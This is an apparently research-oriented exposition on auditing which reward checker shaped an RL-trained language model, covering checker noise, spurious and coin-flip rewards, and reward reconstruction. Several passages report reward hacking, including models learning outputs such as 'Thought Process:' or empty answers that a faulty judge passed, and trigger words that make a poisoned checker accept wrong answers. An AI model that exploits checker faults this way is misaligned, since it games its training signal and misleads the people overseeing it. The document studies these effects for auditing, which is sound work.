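Fifty kilobytes is far too little to determine a learned judge. A judge with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 gigabytes, about 280,000 times as much. Choosing among three named checkers takes only 1.6 bits, but most of the fifty kilobytes records which ordinary answers were right and wrong, which the auditor doesn't need. If the string matcher and the symbolic checker disagree on one response in a thousand, only about 400 of the 400,000 marks help to tell them apart.

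### Random mistakes

Some checkers make mistakes that have nothing to do with the content of the response. Suppose a wrong answer passes at rate a and a right answer fails at rate b, independently of anything else about the response. Right answers then earn 1 − b on average and wrong ones earn a. If V is the mark that an error-free checker would give,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mark}]=a+(1-a-b)\,V$$

Subtracting the group's mean removes the first term and leaves the correct signal multiplied by 1 − a − b. When a + b is below 1, right answers still score higher on average than wrong ones, so training moves the model in the same direction, but more slowly. When a + b equals 1, the marks contain no information about correctness, and when it is above 1, training favours wrong answers.

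An auditor would have trouble detecting the slowdown. With a = b = 0.25, the expected push is half as strong, as it would be with half as many visits. If only the code checker is noisy, code will look rarer in D than it was, because a smaller reward scale has the same effect as a lower frequency.

Distinguishing a from b is harder still, because rates of 0.3 and 0.1 give the same factor, 0.6, whichever way round they are. Dividing by the standard deviation of the marks breaks the tie. For very large groups, the expected push becomes

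$$\frac{(1-a-b)\,p(1-p)}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},\qquad q=a+(1-a-b)\,p$$

where p is the true pass rate and q is the pass rate under the noisy checker.

| Wrong answers that pass (a) | Right answers that fail (b) | Push at p = 0.2 | Push at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

According to this derivation, false passes slow training most on hard problems, and false failures slow it most on easy ones. This may explain why false passes did more damage than false failures in an experiment by Rad and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe. With 1 − a − b fixed at 0.3, a model learning to write code scored 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false failures. It scored only 20.8 even with a clean checker, so the problems were hard for it. But the differences in the table are small, and to use them an auditor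 would need to know D and the pass rates during training accurately.

The reference penalty would have helped reveal the checker's noise. At the penalised optimum, the expected mark replaces V, so the log ratios of right and wrong answers differ by (1 − a − b)/β, and an auditor who knew β could calculate a + b from that difference. Without the penalty, according to Rad and colleagues' idealised analysis, a model trained with a noisy checker eventually reaches the same endpoint as one trained with a clean checker, provided a + b is below 1.

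Very different checkers can produce models with similar scores. When Lv and colleagues inverted the marks on 40 per cent of the training questions, Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct marks. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they inverted only 30 per cent, so the same checker can do little harm to one base model and great harm to another.

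### Mistakes the model can exploit

A checker's mistakes may instead depend on a recognisable feature of the response, such as a particular opening phrase. A model can learn to produce the feature, which makes the mistake visible, but only if the feature raises the reward and already appears often enough to be reinforced. Suppose a fraction f of responses have the feature and earn Δ more on average than the rest. The same algebra that gives the p(1 − p) weighting gives an expected push of f(1 − f)Δ towards the feature. For the same Δ, a feature present in one response in 10,000 gets a push 2,500 times weaker than one present in half of them, and a group of 16 would contain it only about once in 600 visits.

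Egashira and colleagues, whose experiments Gupta and Joshi summarise, tested this on arithmetic. They altered a checker so that it passed wrong answers if the response contained a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the model's accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a clean checker. When it was the opening "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

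Such a trace can reveal a lot about the checker. In one study in the survey, a model trained with a language-model judge came to write only "Thought Process:" in 94 per cent of its outputs. Neither a string matcher nor a symbolic checker would pass a response with no answer in it, so this behaviour alone is good evidence of a judge. In another study, a model began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

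The lack of a trace is much weaker evidence. Li and colleagues, also in the survey, trained ten models on MATH with the same faulty judge and different random seeds. Five collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge passed, and five did not. If an auditor thinks a judge is as likely as not to have this fault, and that the fault leaves a trace half the time, finding no trace lowers the probability of the fault only from one half to one third.

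Some checker faults change the reward but have little effect on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which unit tests that passed incorrect programs raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20.

### When the marks are coin flips

A feature can also become more common even when the checker does not favor it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public set of mathematics problems, using several rewards. One of them passed each response at random with probability 0.5. In the noise formula, a and b are then both 0.5 and the factor is zero, so the model should on average have learned nothing.

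| What earned the mark | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A plausible wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

An auditor who saw the model's score rise by more than 20 points from 49.4 per cent would naturally conclude that the checker rewarded correct answers.

The change in the model's habits could also mislead an auditor. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers to MATH-500 problems, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were more accurate than those without. Training with coin-flip rewards raised the share with code to 95.6 per cent. Shao and colleagues also tried a checker that passed a response only if it contained the word "python", which raised the share above 99 per cent within 20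 steps. An auditor who saw a share in the high nineties might infer that the checker rewarded code, although the rewards could have been random.

Rewarding answers by coin flip did not help every model. Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewards other than correct marking changed the score on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Correct marking did clearly better. Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards don't consistently improve reasoning and can harm it.

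Part of the gain may also come from a low starting point. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowers the accuracy of its base models. Much of the apparent improvement restored the accuracy Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL meant to improve reasoning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training. These objections weaken the claim that the model learned to reason better, but they don't help the auditor, who still sees a large drift under uninformative marks.

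### Three explanations for the gains

With GRPO's usual clipping band of 20 per cent, a token with probability 0.5 reaches the upper limit at 0.6. A token at 0.85 can never reach its upper limit of 1.02, because probabilities stop at 1. Random marks raise and lower token probabilities equally often, but clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently, so the net effect could favour what the model already tends to write.

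Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three ways, and none of those runs reproduced the gain within 650 steps. Results from repeats with other seeds rose or fell by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the original 2025 paper, but the abstract of their February 2026 revision presents the clipping bias as demonstrated.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same main settings and got the opposite result, with accuracy often rising without clipping and sometimes falling with it. They also report that clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. The correction could still matter over hundreds of thousands of rollouts, because a small bias in a constant direction adds up, while the unclipped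 part averages out to zero under random marks. The conflicting runs are therefore better evidence against clipping than the calculation is, but they leave the question unsettled.

Qwen's pretraining data may have included the test questions. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a set of problems released later, Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2 per cent correctly. Random rewards might therefore have made memorised answers easier for Qwen to recall.

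To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, which no model could have memorised. Random marks gave no reliable improvement on them, while correct marks gave a steady one. But the comparison is flawed because the two rewards differed in more than accuracy. Exact decimals were so hard to get that the "correct" reward was a score from 0 to 1 for how close the answer came, which gives a model much more information than a pass or fail. The experiment shows that random marks don't reliably help on these problems, but it doesn't show that they work on MATH-500 because of contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the recall mechanism inside the network. It counts questions that the model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards as leaked, so it is better evidence of how recall might work than of how much of the gain comes from recall.

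**Model strength.** Chen and colleagues argue that a strong model benefits because most of its responses are correct anyway, so random marks do less damage. They support this with similar gains for a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and weaker results for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. But they also say the Llama model's base and teacher were both contaminated with MATH-500, so its gains don't rule out memorisation.

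Another problem with their formula is that it leaves an expected signal of zero for every model, strong or weak. They define damage as the signal that correct marks would have sent to the right answers, minus the signal that random marks actually send. For a group of G responses with n correct, the expected damage is n(G − n)/G, which is also the whole signal under correct marks. With 12 correct out of 16, both equal 3, and with 8 out of 16, both equal 4. The argument can therefore explain why strong models have smoother training curves, but not why they improve.

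### Prompts made of random tokens

The most recent experiments focus on the base model and the prompt rather than the marks. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems to test checkpoints that OLMo 2's developers saved during its training.

One experiment used random tokens as training questions and gave random marks, so neither the questions nor the marks contained any mathematics. The checkpoint started at 20.5 per cent on real held-out problems. When the prompt kept an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5 per cent. When the prompt contained only random tokens, every measurement in all 32 runs stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. The typical gain with the instruction was presumably much smaller than the best run's, but both conditions had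 32 runs, and only the one with the instruction produced a large gain.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues took a checkpoint from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after a little training on more carefully chosen text. They trained both on the same stored responses with the same random marks, 16 times for each source of responses.

| Who wrote the responses | Who learned from them | Starting accuracy | Mean gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
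|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same data, so response quality can't be the whole explanation. Leaked test questions can't be the whole explanation either, since the problems were synthetic. Clipping may still contribute. Gupta and Joshi leave the cause open, which seems right.

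In some models, the drift reflects the prompts and the base model's existing habits more than the checker's marks. In the best random-token run, an auditor comparing the base and trained models would have seen signs of successful practice on mathematics problems with an accurate checker, though the developer had used neither.

To guard against this mistake, the auditor could train a control copy of the base model on similar problems with coin-flip marks and attribute to the checker only the drift beyond the copy's. This would take several runs, because the results vary so much by seed. Timing is another clue. With correct marks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of Python rose sharply and later fell as its reasoning in words improved, whereas with coin flips it kept rising. The text of the answers is a weaker guide. Wu and colleagues measured how much the answers to MATH-500 questions overlapped before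 and after training, on a scale where 1 means identical, and found an overlap of 0.60 after random marks and 0.56 after correct ones.

### Reconstructing a reward from behaviour

Some researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning to recover rewards from language models, though the models were trained by RLHF. In an early attempt, *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues trained two small Pythia models, with 70 and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then paired non-toxic text from the trained model with toxic text from its base and fitted a score that ranked the non-toxic text higher. The score predicted human preferences with up to 85 per cent accuracy. But the researchers chose the pairs by toxicity, which they already knew was the property being rewarded, and an auditor of an unknown checker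 wouldn't know which property to sort by.

Beigi and colleagues' method, IR³, doesn't need that clue, because it contrasts the trained model's responses with the base model's, whatever they contain. The reconstructed rewards matched the true ones closely, though the rank correlation was only 0.81 for one of the five reward models. Beigi and colleagues also trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new models' responses to the original trained models' between 46 and 49 per cent of the time, so the two were nearly indistinguishable. When they broke the reward into features, they found 22 suspicious ones in a model with a bias towards long answers, including features for padding and needless restatement. This step required known bad responses, and they say 100 to 500 are enough.

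These results depend on a reference penalty, because IR³ starts from the closed form. Without a penalty, the log ratio between the two models has a different meaning. Chen and colleagues use an idealised update in which each step multiplies a response's probability by the exponential of its advantage times the step size η, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If we treat a whole response as one action and apply this update at every visit to problem x, the result is

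$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}=\eta\sum_{t}\tilde A_t(x,y)-C(x)$$

Here Ã_t is the advantage credited to response y at visit t, which is zero if the group didn't contain y, and C(x) is the same for all responses to x. The log ratio is therefore a running total of advantages. The derivation relies on simplified assumptions, but it shows three ways reading the total as a reward goes wrong.

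The total grows with the number of times training visits a problem. At a pass rate of one half, right answers average +1 and wrong ones −1, so each visit widens the gap between them by about 2η. If training visited one problem ten times and another once, the reconstructed reward for right answers would be at least ten times as high on the first problem, even though the checker marked both by the same rule.

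Correct answers that the model never wrote during training earn no reward. In the example with 1/2, a model trained with the symbolic checker would come to favour 1/2 over 0.5 because it had written only 1/2. The reconstructed checker would then look like a string matcher, even though the real one accepts both forms.

Coin flips average zero, but they also produce a total, because some responses win more tosses than others. The reconstruction would treat those responses as valuable, and in the Qwen experiment it would probably show a reward for writing Python. Joselowitz and colleagues' approach doesn't use the log-ratio formula, but it also assumes that the reward favoured whatever became more common, so it would probably give the same wrong result.

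### Using the problems to test the checker

Knowing D makes the search for V easier. The auditor can sample the base model's responses to the training problems, mark them with every candidate checker and list the responses on which the candidates disagree. These responses are only a stand-in for those sampled during training, because the model changed as it trained, but they show roughly where the choice of checker could have mattered. If all the candidates pass every response to a problem, or all fail every one, that problem can't help the auditor determine which checker the developer used.

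Suppose D includes many problems with fractional answers. The base model gets half of them right and writes a tenth of its right answers as decimals. A symbolic checker accepts both forms, so training gives no reason to expect their ratio to change. A string matcher whose reference answers are fractions rejects every decimal. With η = 0.1 and ten visits per problem, the idealised update under the string matcher lowers the log-odds of a decimal against a fraction by at least 2, which cuts decimals from 10 per cent of right answers to at most 1.5 per cent. A few hundred right answers from the trained model would be enough to show the difference.

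The same measurement is much weaker evidence about the checker if D is unknown. A developer who used only problems with integer answers might also produce a model that avoids decimals, because a preference for short, exact answers could carry over to fractions. An auditor who assumed that D contained fractions would attribute the avoidance to a string-matching checker. An auditor who knew that it didn't would see that training never tested how the checker handles them.

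The auditor can probe for exploitable faults in a similar way. To look for the checker that accepts answers off by one, the auditor would check whether near misses became more common relative to other wrong answers on the problems in D with references of 10,000 or more. A clear increase would be hard to explain if the checker were accurate, especially if the coin-flip control didn't show it. If D has no such problems, testing the trained model on new ones can't help, because its behaviour there depends only on how it generalises. The auditor can then report only that checkers with and without the fault both fit the evidence.
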